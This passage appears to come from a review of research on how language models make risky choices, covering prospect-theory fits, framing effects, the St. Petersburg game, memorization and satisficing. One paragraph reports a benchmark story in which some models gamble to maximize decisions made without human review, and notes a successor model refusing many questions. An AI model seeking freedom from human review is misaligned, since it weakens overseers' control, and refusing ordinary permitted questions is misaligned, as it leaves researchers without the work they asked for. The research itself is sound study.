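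Ge and colleagues suggest that asking conversational models for mathematics may make them wordier without making them better at it. Whether a model chooses or explains first could also matter. The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model could easily write the letter first. Language models produce text in order, so an explanation written after the letter cannot have influenced the choice. The experiment did not separate models that explained first from those that chose first.

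### What the fitted parameters show

To find out why the choices differed, Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory to them. None of their gambles mixed gains with losses, which makes loss aversion impossible to measure separately: in a choice between two losses, doubling λ has exactly the same effect as doubling β. They therefore dropped λ and estimated decisiveness separately for gains and losses, on a scale from 0.01 to 1,000. These were the results when the prompt stated the odds:

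| Chooser | σ | γ | β for gains | β for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.84 | 815 | 857 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 | 149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 |

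Most models have nearly the same σ and γ as people. The big differences are in decisiveness, which is very high for the reasoning models and much lower for people and the other models. For people facing losses, it is at the bottom of the scale. Because the figures pool everyone's answers, this could mean either that people chose almost at random or that about half firmly preferred one option and half the other.

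Small differences in σ and γ can still change the choice, because the options are close in subjective value. With GPT-5.1's parameters, the 80 per cent chance of $5,000 is worth 0.737 of the subjective value of a certain $5,000, slightly more than the sure $3,500, which is worth 0.733. With the human parameters, the gamble is worth only 0.727, which is less than the sure amount.

Three pairs of gambles are also too few to determine the parameters. GPT-5.1's values look mildly risk averse, while those of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open-weight reasoning model, look risk seeking (σ = 1.33, γ = 1.16). Yet both sets of values predict the same choices as a payoff maximizer would make in all three pairs. Their predictions differ for the gamble at the start of this section, where GPT-5.1's values predict choosing the sure $65 and Olmo's predict choosing the 70 per cent chance of $100. The experiment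 can't show which prediction is right, or whether both models would just calculate the expected value.

The human estimates are just as fragile. When Ge and colleagues used the standard version of prospect theory, with a single β and a λ, the estimate of σ for people fell from 0.87 to 0.04, which indicates extreme risk aversion. The two versions fitted the choices about equally well. Ge and colleagues advise reading the parameters as rough descriptions instead of precise measurements.

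The questions that showed payoff histories give stronger evidence that the leading reasoning models maximize expected value, probably because the random lists of payoffs added variety. There were 48 basic questions of this kind, compared with six that stated the odds. For the history questions, σ and γ were between 0.98 and 1.01 for all three models, almost exactly the values for a payoff maximizer.

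### The effect of training

The leading reasoning and conversational models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so Ge and colleagues also compared open-weight models from the same families. In each of these pairs, the developer had trained one version for conversation and the other for mathematics or reasoning:

| Model | Version | β for gains | β for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Conversational | 57 | 0.01 |
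| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematical | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | Conversational | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B | Reasoning | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Conversational | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All three mathematical or reasoning versions were more decisive and closer to the payoff maximizer. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference. The benefit was less consistent when the models had to read histories. In that condition, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B had a β of only 7 for gains and 0.82 for losses, while the larger Qwen3-30B reasoning version had a β above 580 for both.

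The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its Olmo models from several points in post-training, which helps narrow down when the difference arises. The two Olmo-3-7B models already differed after the stage in which they learned from example answers. Later stages, which used preferences between answers and then tasks with checkable solutions, had no systematic effect.

The conclusion is less clear because the Allen Institute built the conversational version from the reasoning version, after that version had been trained on examples of reasoning. The conversational version therefore had some of the reasoning training, and it became less like the payoff maximizer after further training on other examples. One possible explanation is that it could still compare the gambles but had stopped writing out the steps. Reasoning models normally do write them out, so the comparison does not show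 how much of their advantage comes from greater skill and how much from doing this.

### Even gambles with small stakes

The gambles that Marks and Vollberg used were simpler and more varied. Their main question was how language models rate the feelings that come with winning and losing, but they also had nine post-trained models choose between 50:50 gambles and sure amounts. The stakes were between £0.20 and £12. Each model made 2,700 choices, many of them between options with similar expected values. For five of the models, the gamble was the choice in the following percentages of cases:

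| Model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9 | 0.2 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 2.6 | 27.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5 | 10.8 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9 | 22.8 | 10.8 |

GPT-5.2 almost always chose the option with the higher expected value. When the two were equal, it usually took the sure amount, which doesn't lower the average payoff and suggests at most a slight aversion to risk. GPT-4o mini took most of the good gambles but also more than half of the bad ones, so it usually wasn't comparing the values correctly. Llama 4 Maverick turned down most gambles, whether they were good or bad. Risk aversion alone doesn't explain this well, because a risk-averse model should still be much more willing to take the better gambles.

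Some of these gambles offered a possible gain and a possible loss, so Marks and Vollberg could also use them to measure loss aversion. Estimates of λ for the nine models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2.25 for people in the standard estimate and 1.96 in a recent review. Marks and Vollberg did not test people themselves, but earlier human studies suggest that most of these models were much less loss averse than people.

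When asked to rate single outcomes, most of the models rated gains more strongly than losses of the same size. These ratings did not reliably predict the models' choices any better than the amounts of money did.

Kimi K2.5 usually chose well, but it chose worse when each prompt included its previous trials and answers. The share of good gambles it took fell from 94.3 to 73.9 per cent, and the share of bad gambles it took rose from 10.0 to 26.1 per cent.

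### Newer models and higher stakes

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, studied how attitudes to risk have changed across model generations. They had OpenAI models choose between a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount that ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. The gamble's expected value was 10 tokens, but a risk-neutral chooser's certainty equivalent came out at about 9.5 because the sure amounts were whole numbers and the calculation placed the switching point between 9 and 10.

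GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, so it gave up a good deal of expected value for safety. GPT-5.1's was 9.29 and GPT-5.6's was 9.49, which is risk neutral. The small versions varied more, but those of GPT-5.6 were within half a token of risk neutrality. These tests did not use OpenAI's separate reasoning mode, although some prompts asked the models to think before answering. Early models were closer to risk neutral when they could think first and when they saw all the offers together. Both conditions make it easier to calculate and compare expected values.

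Results with a few tokens did not carry over to large sums. Mikaelson and colleagues tested six models on dollar gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at $10, but at $10 million it gave up about 8 per cent of the expected value to avoid the gamble. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10 per cent at $10 and 24 per cent at $10 million. People also become more cautious at higher stakes, so the models may have learned this from human text. Llama 4 Maverick's attitude to risk evidently depends on how researchers measure it, since it stayed within 4 per cent of risk neutrality at every stake but turned down most of the good gambles in Marks and Vollberg's experiment.

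Some models were also more risk-averse when choosing for a person than for themselves. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent for the token gamble was 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models showed no such difference.

The contrast was sharper in realistic stories. In one, a manager of teachers' pensions had to choose between a predictable return of, for example, 5.5 per cent a year and an even chance of 12 or 2 per cent, which averages 7. Claude Opus 5 noted that the risky fund had the higher average return but rejected it, arguing that pensions are fixed promises and that retired teachers could not easily recover from a shortfall. This is a sensible expected-utility argument, because it gives more weight to money the fund needs than to money it could do without, but an expected-value test counts the choice as a failure.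 GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk averse in this story but close to risk neutral in nearly all the others.

In another story, the model chose between a guaranteed number of decisions it could make without human review and a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10 such decisions in every hundred, an average of 45. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol took the gamble over a guaranteed 34 because 45 was higher. Opus 5 took a guaranteed 14 over the gamble and wrote that independence was not something it should try to maximize. Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of the 13 stories. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis.

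When older models chose the option with the lower expected value, they had usually done the arithmetic correctly but let details of the story outweigh it. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other language models classify 13,538 replies in which a model made such a choice. Most of the older models stated an expected value in at least 93 per cent of these replies, and it was rarely wrong. Newer models were more likely to ignore the story. Among replies that maximized expected value, the share that never discussed the situation rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6. This analysis relies on what the models wrote, which may not be the real cause of their choices.

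The trend toward expected value therefore seems to come at least partly from a change in how models use a calculation they could already perform. This change makes them better decision makers only if the numbers in the question capture everything that matters. The benchmark also used only 50:50 gambles, so it provides little evidence about how models treat small chances of very large gains or losses.

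### Contracts with uncertain odds

In all these experiments, the prompt contained the odds. Outside the laboratory, a decision maker usually has to estimate them, and wrong estimates can lead to bad choices even under a good choice rule. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by offering models contracts to write short computer programs. A correct program earned $1, and an incorrect one cost $1. For each of nine consecutive contracts, the model stated its chance of success, decided whether to accept, and learned the outcome if it accepted.

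If the chance of success is p, the expected profit is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so a payoff maximizer accepts whenever p is above one half. Barkan and colleagues found that each model mostly accepted contracts when its stated confidence was above a certain cutoff and declined them otherwise. The models' cutoffs were generally above one half, which implies risk aversion.

The models still made poor decisions because they were overconfident. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model would succeed at half of them, but every model predicted a higher success rate, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although it got only slightly better at predicting which tasks it could do.

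Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models were approximately rational given their own estimates, partly because each model's choices fit a utility function that rises with profit. But their calculation guarantees that the function rises, as long as the cutoff is between 0 and 100 per cent. If a model is indifferent between accepting and declining at a cutoff of 70 per cent, for example, then 0.7 times the utility gained from winning a dollar must equal 0.3 times the utility lost by losing one. Losing a dollar must therefore matter 2.33 times as much as winning one. A different cutoff would change this ratio, but the function would still rise with profit.

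The better evidence is that the models kept to their cutoffs, though the prompt helped by telling them to maximize profit and to decline contracts when they weren't confident. They also had to state their confidence immediately before deciding, which made it easy to make the decision match. The high cutoffs might not reflect risk aversion, since a model that tends to overstate its chances would do well to require a stated confidence above 50 per cent. Barkan and colleagues had no human participants, so the experiment does not show whether people would have done better.

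### Gambles and everyday advice

A model's choices between gambles may reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave 54 models two sets of gambles, with prizes from $10 to $1 billion, and two standard questionnaires about willingness to take risks. They also asked the models for advice on hundreds of real dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training and start a new career, and had another language model judge how risky each model's advice was.

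The questionnaires predicted which models would give riskier advice, but the gambles did not. In Fish and colleagues' experiments with 547 people, who could win real money in the gambles, the questionnaires likewise helped predict whether someone preferred riskier advice about their own dilemmas, but their choices between gambles did not. An expected-value score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will advise someone to quit their job.

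## Sensitivity to wording, order and framing

A choice between gambles can also depend on how someone describes them. Description invariance is the formal name for the requirement that it shouldn't. Expected utility theory builds this in, because it attaches utilities to outcomes and not to the words for them. The pair of questions from Kahneman and Tversky that Bini and colleagues put to models shows how people violate it:

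| Wording | Starting money | Sure option | Gamble | Final wealth, sure option | Final wealth, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | $1,000 | Gain $500 | Even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing | $1,500 | $2,000 or $1,000 |
| Loss | $2,000 | Lose $500 | Even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |

The final wealth is identical, but most people switch from the sure option to the gamble, as prospect theory predicts. With the standard value of 0.88 for σ, a gain of $500 has a subjective value of about 237 and a gain of $1,000 about 437. A 50% chance of $1,000 is therefore worth about 218, less than the 237 for the sure $500. The signs reverse for losses, so the sure loss feels worse than the gamble. Loss aversion does not affect this choice, since λ multiplies both losses equally.

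Switching doesn't lower the expected value here, but it can still cost money. Someone who pays $10 to swap the gamble for the sure amount under the gain wording, then pays $10 to swap back under the loss wording, ends up with the same gamble and $20 less.

The best-known framing experiment is Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem from 1981, in which 600 people are at risk. One program saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiment 72 per cent of people chose the certain program when the question described lives saved, but only 22 per cent did when it described deaths. Some of these people may have been consistent, because "200 people are saved" can mean that at least 200 are saved, while "400 people will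 die" doesn't allow for more survivors. The money questions avoid this problem by stating exact amounts.

### Human heuristics and quirks of the machine

A framing effect is humanlike if it runs in the same direction as it does in people, toward the sure option for gains and toward the gamble for losses. Language models' choices also change with features unrelated to gains or losses, such as the order of the options, the punctuation of the prompt, or the required answer format. Only the humanlike effect is evidence of a human heuristic. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that connects some feature of the problem to a choice, such as "play safe when ahead," so it predicts which option will be chosen under which wording. A preference for the letter A favors whichever option the researcher labeled A, regardless of its risk.

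Researchers can easily mistake an effect of option order for a bias. Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of written text. One question offered a choice between two equally expensive programs, one that eliminated a risk completely and one that prevented more harm overall. People tend to favor eliminating a risk, which psychologists call zero-risk bias. Jev chose the program that prevented more harm in 99.6 per cent of trials when it was listed second, but in only 65.6 per cent when it was listed first. A researcher who used only one order would have found either almost no bias or a substantial one.

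Some small open-weight models kept picking the same position after Buchanan and Foster swapped two portfolios, and GPT-3.5 became less consistent when Chen and colleagues changed only how they stated the prices. People react to order too, so comparing them with models requires looking at the size of the effect as well as its direction. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models barely reacted to the order of the options or to a switch from gains to losses, while conversational models reacted strongly to both. They also found that people were closer to the reasoning models.

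However, the result for gains and losses is harder to interpret, because Ge and colleagues turned a chance of winning $5,000 into a chance of losing $5,000, which changes the outcomes as well as the wording. They also score the typical human pattern, choosing a sure gain but gambling to avoid a sure loss, as perfectly consistent. Someone who took the sure amount both times would score zero.

### Gain and loss wording with the same outcomes

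Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, kept the outcomes fixed. They wrote four scenarios modeled on the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The safe option always kept a third of what was at risk, and the gamble kept everything or nothing. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version, and the safe option was equally likely to be A or B, so a preference for one letter could not create the effect. All six models answered directly, without reasoning first. They chose the safe option in the following percentages of trials:

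| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap in points | Gap after reading up to four notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 28 | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83 | 23 | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 59 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 70 | 27 | 7 |

All six gaps are in the same direction as in humans, and four are larger than the 50-point gap in the original disease problem. Llama 4 Maverick had turned down most gambles in Marks and Vollberg's experiment, but here it accepted 95 per cent of gambles under the loss wording. The size of the effect was much less stable than its direction. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the scenarios without changing the numbers or the frame, the gap varied by between 7 and 50 points, depending on the model.

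The last column comes from trials in which the model could first read short notes about the options' cost, reliability, worst case and similar matters. The notes reduced the gap for every model except GPT-4o mini. But most of the notes counted against the gamble, so the models may simply have had more reasons to choose the safe option.

Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. When students had read at most one note, they chose the safe option in 69 per cent of decisions under the gain wording and 49 per cent under the loss wording. These results do not establish that the models are more sensitive to wording than people, because the students saw two topics only as gains and the other two only as losses, always in the same order.

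Wording also affects reasoning models, at least when they give advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 new dilemmas about health, money, careers and legal claims. Each dilemma had two versions that stated the same odds differently, for example as an 80 per cent chance of success or a 20 per cent chance of not succeeding. The models had to answer "yes," "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action. Their answers changed with the wording in 32.4 per cent of cases. The rate was 63 per cent for GPT-4o mini, about 33 per cent for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 22 per cent for the least sensitive model, a version of Qwen3.

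Answers flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 per cent of cases. The most common change was from uncertainty under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. Loss wording therefore turned the models away from the risky action, whereas in the disease problem it turns people toward the gamble. The two results are compatible because the disease problem describes both options as losses, while Zhang and colleagues reworded only the action under consideration. In a follow-up test, converting the odds to one standard form before asking for advice cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent. This means that much of the problem lies in how the models handle differently worded probabilities.

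### Stories and equations

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, asked whether framing effects come from the language of a story. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model o3. Each story offered a sure 0.5 points, a 50 per cent chance of 1 point, or a 25 per cent chance of 2 points. All three have an expected value of 0.5. The points stood for things like territory, market share or a lead in a championship game, and each model answered each version 25 times. Across the five models, these percentages of answers took the sure option:

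| Story | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8 | 8.0 |
| Border dispute | 67.5 | 25.2 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0 | 24.8 |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6 | 24.2 |
| Business merger | 62.4 | 65.6 |
| Trade route | 82.1 | 88.0 |
| Career change | 41.6 | 87.2 |

The championship game and the military crises produced the pattern seen in humans, while the career story produced the opposite. The reasoning models were no less affected than the others. Payne concluded that the models had learned different attitudes to risk from the language of sport, war and careers.

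His stories do not isolate wording, though, because the facts often differ between the two versions. In the championship game, the score is tied in the gain version, but the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left in the loss version. A coach might sensibly take more risks when far behind. The loss version of the career story adds widespread layoffs, which are a good reason to take a guaranteed job. The French translation is a cleaner test of description invariance because it is the same border story in another language. With the translation, the share taking the sure option in the gain version fell from 67.5 to 40.0 per cent.

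Payne then replaced the stories with formulas and gave them to GPT-4o and o3. The formulas defined the value of each outcome as its number of points and asked for the option with the highest expected value, so the correct answer was a tie regardless of framing. When the models could say that several options were equally good, they did so in 396 of 400 runs, whether or not the starting point was a loss. When they had to choose, they took the sure option every time. Payne took this as proof that framing effects disappear without a story, but the experiment shows only that both models could do the arithmetic and that they broke ties in favor of certainty. A fairer comparison would have given the same instruction with the stories, or left it out of both versions.

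The ties may also explain why reasoning did not help in Payne's experiment but helped so much in Ge and colleagues' experiment. Most of Ge and colleagues' gambles had a clear winner on expected value, so a model that calculated it had an answer that did not depend on the wording. In Payne's stories, o3 calculated the expected values in about 85 per cent of its military answers, but the options were equal, so it had only the story to help it choose between them.

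### Induced emotions

Researchers can also add an emotion to the description without changing the options. In people, fear usually reduces risk taking and anger increases it, even when the cause of the emotion is unrelated to the decision. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same is true of reasoning models, mainly Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with its reasoning mode on.

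With no emotion induced, Qwen3-4B chose almost like a payoff maximizer between a sure amount and a gamble. It switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's expected value was higher. Its fitted utility was nearly proportional to money, it weighted probabilities almost at face value, and it showed little loss aversion.

Tak and colleagues then induced emotions by putting an emotional persona or a short emotional story in the prompt. They also used activation steering, which left the prompt unchanged and added a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal calculations. Prompted fear nearly stopped the model from gambling, however good the odds, while prompted anger made it take gambles worth less than the sure amount. Steering shifted choices in the same directions but less strongly, and the model still gambled more when the expected value was higher.

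The effects of prompting are poor evidence of a human bias. In Tak and colleagues' example, the model concludes that it should gamble but declines because the user wants it to show fear. This is role-playing, much like GPT-3 choosing selfishly when Horton told it to care only about its own payoff. The effects of steering are more interesting because instructions cannot explain them, but they were smaller and less reliable.

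Even without an emotion, Qwen3-4B violated description invariance in a way that people do not. People usually demand more money to give up an object than they would pay for it, which economists call the endowment effect. Qwen3-4B's selling prices were lower than its buying prices. Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may have biased it toward fair prices over its own gain. The compensation it required also fell as delays grew longer, though this mostly did not happen with Qwen3-8B, a larger model in the same family.

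### The St. Petersburg game

A model can give a humanlike answer to one question through a process quite unlike human caution. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases using the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance of first getting heads on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play.

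Most of the 28 models that Huang and colleagues tested also named low prices. At temperature 0.7, 26 named a finite price, and the median was $10. At temperature 0, 25 did, and the median was $20. Most still named a finite price when the prompt first asked for the expected value, so ignorance of the mathematics does not explain the low prices.

Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars if heads never appeared. The expected value is then $21, made up of $1 for each toss and $1 for the case with no heads. Depending on the temperature, they classed 25 or 26 of the 28 models as following the expected value, which normally meant bidding exactly $21.

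Many models therefore offered more for the limited game than for the original. The limited game never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less, so nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to bid more for it, whatever their attitude to risk. The most likely explanation is that the models answered with the expected value when it was finite and gave a typical human answer when it was infinite.

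Other changes to the game had similar effects. When the player had $10,000 and 100 plays, 13 to 15 models bid $100 a play, the most the budget allowed. When Huang and colleagues gave the player a low-, middle- or high-paid job, only four to six models raised their bids steadily with income. Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt left about two-thirds of the response patterns unchanged.

Huang and colleagues compared models with people only indirectly, because they based the humanlike response on earlier research and did not give people the same questions. They also excluded models that could not calculate the expected value of the original game, which would tend to raise the share of models that followed expected value in the limited game. Neither point affects the finding that bids went up when the game got worse.

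### Do models just repeat famous experiments?

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could recall questions from four popular questionnaires and how to score them. A model that shows a framing effect on the disease problem might likewise only be recognizing the problem and giving the answer people are known to give.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this directly on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. He used the classic disease problem and an invented scenario with the same structure. In half of the trials, the prompt also named the psychological effect under study. The table shows the share of sure choices under the gain wording minus the share under the loss wording, which is about 0.50 in people:

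| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Invented scenario | 0.02 | 0.79 |

When the prompt did not name the experiment, the model nearly always took the sure option, even in the famous problem, so the familiar text alone was evidently not enough to produce the famous answer. The effect when the prompt did name the experiment was stronger in the invented scenario than in the famous one, so the model was not just repeating the published result. It may instead have been imitating how subjects in framing experiments generally behave. Adding one sentence that described the model as skeptical and independent reversed the effect in both scenarios when the experiment was named, which also suggests role-playing. Bose used only one model and one scenario of each kind for this test.

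Jev reacted differently. Imperatrice and colleagues found that Jev almost always chose the certain option in the disease problem, but the loss wording raised the probability it gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points on average. In an edited version of the problem, the loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points. The humanlike shift appeared only in the familiar version, as the memorization objection predicts.

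Familiarity can also make a model look more rational than it is. Jev correctly answered a well-known problem of the same type as the Linda problem in all 500 trials, but got an edited version wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95 per cent. It was wrong 54 per cent of the time on 30 further problems of this type.

Memorized answers cannot explain all of the wording effects. Zhang and colleagues used new dilemmas, and the six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested showed large gaps in stories about storms, reserve funds and disease. But after GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o received the notes, nearly all of their remaining gap came from the outbreak story with outcomes worded as deaths. The cause may be memorization of this famous problem or the mention of people dying.

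Even in a new story, a model may draw on the many descriptions in its training data of people playing safe when ahead and gambling when behind. It could learn that pattern without memorizing any particular experiment, then either apply it as its own rule of thumb or produce it because the situation seems to call for it. To help separate these explanations, Bose proposes naming the wrong experiment in the prompt and checking whether the model's choices fit the named experiment or the actual task.

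## Satisficing in tasks that require search or learning

In the choices discussed so far, the options were already listed. Often people have to find their options and decide when to stop looking. Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people usually cannot compare every option, because they don't know all the options and couldn't do the calculations if they did. He proposed a simpler procedure, later called satisficing.

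### Aspiration levels

In Simon's example, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. A satisficer takes the first offer of at least $15,000. This price is the seller's aspiration level, which separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory outcomes.

The aspiration level rises with experience when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A seller who gets only low offers eventually settles for less, though a more persistent seller might look for more buyers instead. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) turns both adjustments into an algorithm and cites a 2011 experiment in which people searched in sequence and stopped at a satisfactory option.

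Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon tried it on two chess positions by looking for a good move instead of the best one. Each position had about 10²⁴ possible continuations over the next sixteen moves, but he needed to examine fewer than 100.

### Satisficers and maximizers with search costs

A maximizer also stops early when searching is expensive, so stopping early doesn't by itself make someone a satisficer. Suppose that offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, and that seeing another one costs $2. For someone who already has an offer of $80, the next has a 20 per cent chance of being higher, and if it is, it will be $10 higher on average. The expected gain from another offer is therefore $2, the same as its cost. The maximizer stops at the first offer of $80 or more, and so does a satisficer with an aspiration level of $80. Lecture notes from Columbia University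 also make the point that optimal search can lead to a rule of stopping at a threshold.

The maximizer calculates its threshold, while the satisficer adjusts its threshold as the search goes on. If the cost of each look rises to $8, the maximizer's threshold drops to $60 immediately, but the satisficer's falls only after the search has gone badly. Simon showed that, for someone selling a house, the best acceptance price on any day equals the expected sale price if the house doesn't sell that day. To calculate it, the seller must know the probabilities of all future offers. Simon's satisficer instead starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

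A single menu of two options cannot separate these choosers. The table shows what each would take from three menus, reading the options in the order given:

| Chooser | $60, then $90 | $90, then $60 | $40, then $90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| Satisficer with a level of $70 | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| Satisficer with a level of $50 | $60 | $90 | $90 |
| Someone who always takes the first option | $60 | $90 | $40 |

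The maximizer and the satisficer with a level of $70 always make the same choice. The satisficer with a level of $50 takes $60 from the first menu, which looks like an error. Swapping the options rules out a constant preference for $60, but only the third menu distinguishes this satisficer from someone who always takes the first option.

A noisy maximizer, who tries to pick the best option but sometimes makes mistakes, might also take the $60. These mistakes should become rarer as the gap between the options widens, so raising the $90 to $900 would nearly eliminate them. The satisficer with a level of $50 would still take $60 whenever it came first. By this test, the small open-weight models in Buchanan and Foster's experiment looked more like noisy maximizers, because they never stuck to one position when one portfolio was clearly better.

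Even then, a language model receives the whole menu before it answers, so researchers can't tell whether it considered the options in sequence. They can avoid this problem by revealing the options one at a time. In one game from *LatentGym* (2026), a collection of test environments, a model sees 20 values in turn and must accept or skip each one. In *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (Goldstein, Suri and colleagues, 2017), people played a similar game repeatedly. Their choices fit a threshold rule, and their thresholds were close to optimal after a few games.

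### Repeated choices with feedback

Aspiration levels also apply when someone repeatedly chooses between the same options. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) analyzes a rule that scores each option by multiplying its share of past choices by its average payoff minus the aspiration level. Suppose someone has chosen option A in 80 per cent of rounds, averaging 60 points, and B in the other 20 per cent, averaging 70. With an aspiration level of 50, A scores 0.8 × 10 = 8 and B scores 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the chooser stays with A although B has the higher average. With a level of 80, A scores −16 and B scores −2, so the chooser switches to B. Satisficers therefore stick with familiar options when their payoffs meet the aspiration level and explore when they fall short.

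A cruder version, called win-stay, lose-shift, is to keep choosing an option as long as it pays something and switch when it doesn't. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared the choices of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people with this strategy and two others. One was to choose whichever option paid more in the previous round, and the other was to choose the option with the higher average payoff so far.

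Each subject chose between A and B 100 times without knowing the odds, and after each round saw what both options had paid. The models played either in an ongoing chat or with a full record of past rounds in every prompt. They chose B in the following percentages of rounds:

| A pays | B pays | Better on average | People | Gemini, chat | Gemini, record | GPT, chat | GPT, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
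| 0 | 1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | A | 71 | 85 | 74 | 82 | 90 |
| 0 | −1 (90%) or 10 (10%) | B | 28 | 14 | 16 | 49 | 33 |
| 6 or 0 | 8 or 0, in the same rounds as A | B | 91 | 67 | 96 | 59 | 77 |
| 6 or 0 | 9 or 0, in the opposite rounds | B | 65 | 50 | 61 | 51 | 53 |

In the first two tasks, people and models both favored the worse option, as if they gave too little weight to the rare large payoff. Their round-by-round choices show that they did so for different reasons. On average, the models chose whichever option had just paid more between 78 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for people. When playing the last task in a chat, both models did this every time, so they chose B only about half the time and earned 1.5 points less on average whenever they chose A. People became more likely to switch after any surprising payoff, even one that rewarded their last choice. Horowitz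 and Plonsky suggest that people were looking for patterns in the sequence.

GPT-4o mini came closest to satisficing in the second task. In the chat version, 92 per cent of its choices fit win-stay, lose-shift, and 56 per cent fit the strategy of following the last winner. Option A never earned any points and option B usually lost one, so a chooser who insists on gaining points keeps switching between them, whereas Simon's satisficer would eventually lower its aspiration level and settle. The pattern also depended on the format. When GPT-4o mini received the full record, only 44 per cent of its choices fit win-stay, lose-shift.

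Larger models did much better in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 took three standard psychological tests, and 120 people took each test for comparison.

The first test, the Iowa Gambling Task, has four decks of cards. Two pay well each time but carry penalties that make them worse in the long run than the other two, which pay less each time. All five language models chose the better decks more often than people did over 80 rounds. Li and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices and found that the language models learned faster than people and picked the deck with the highest estimated value more consistently.

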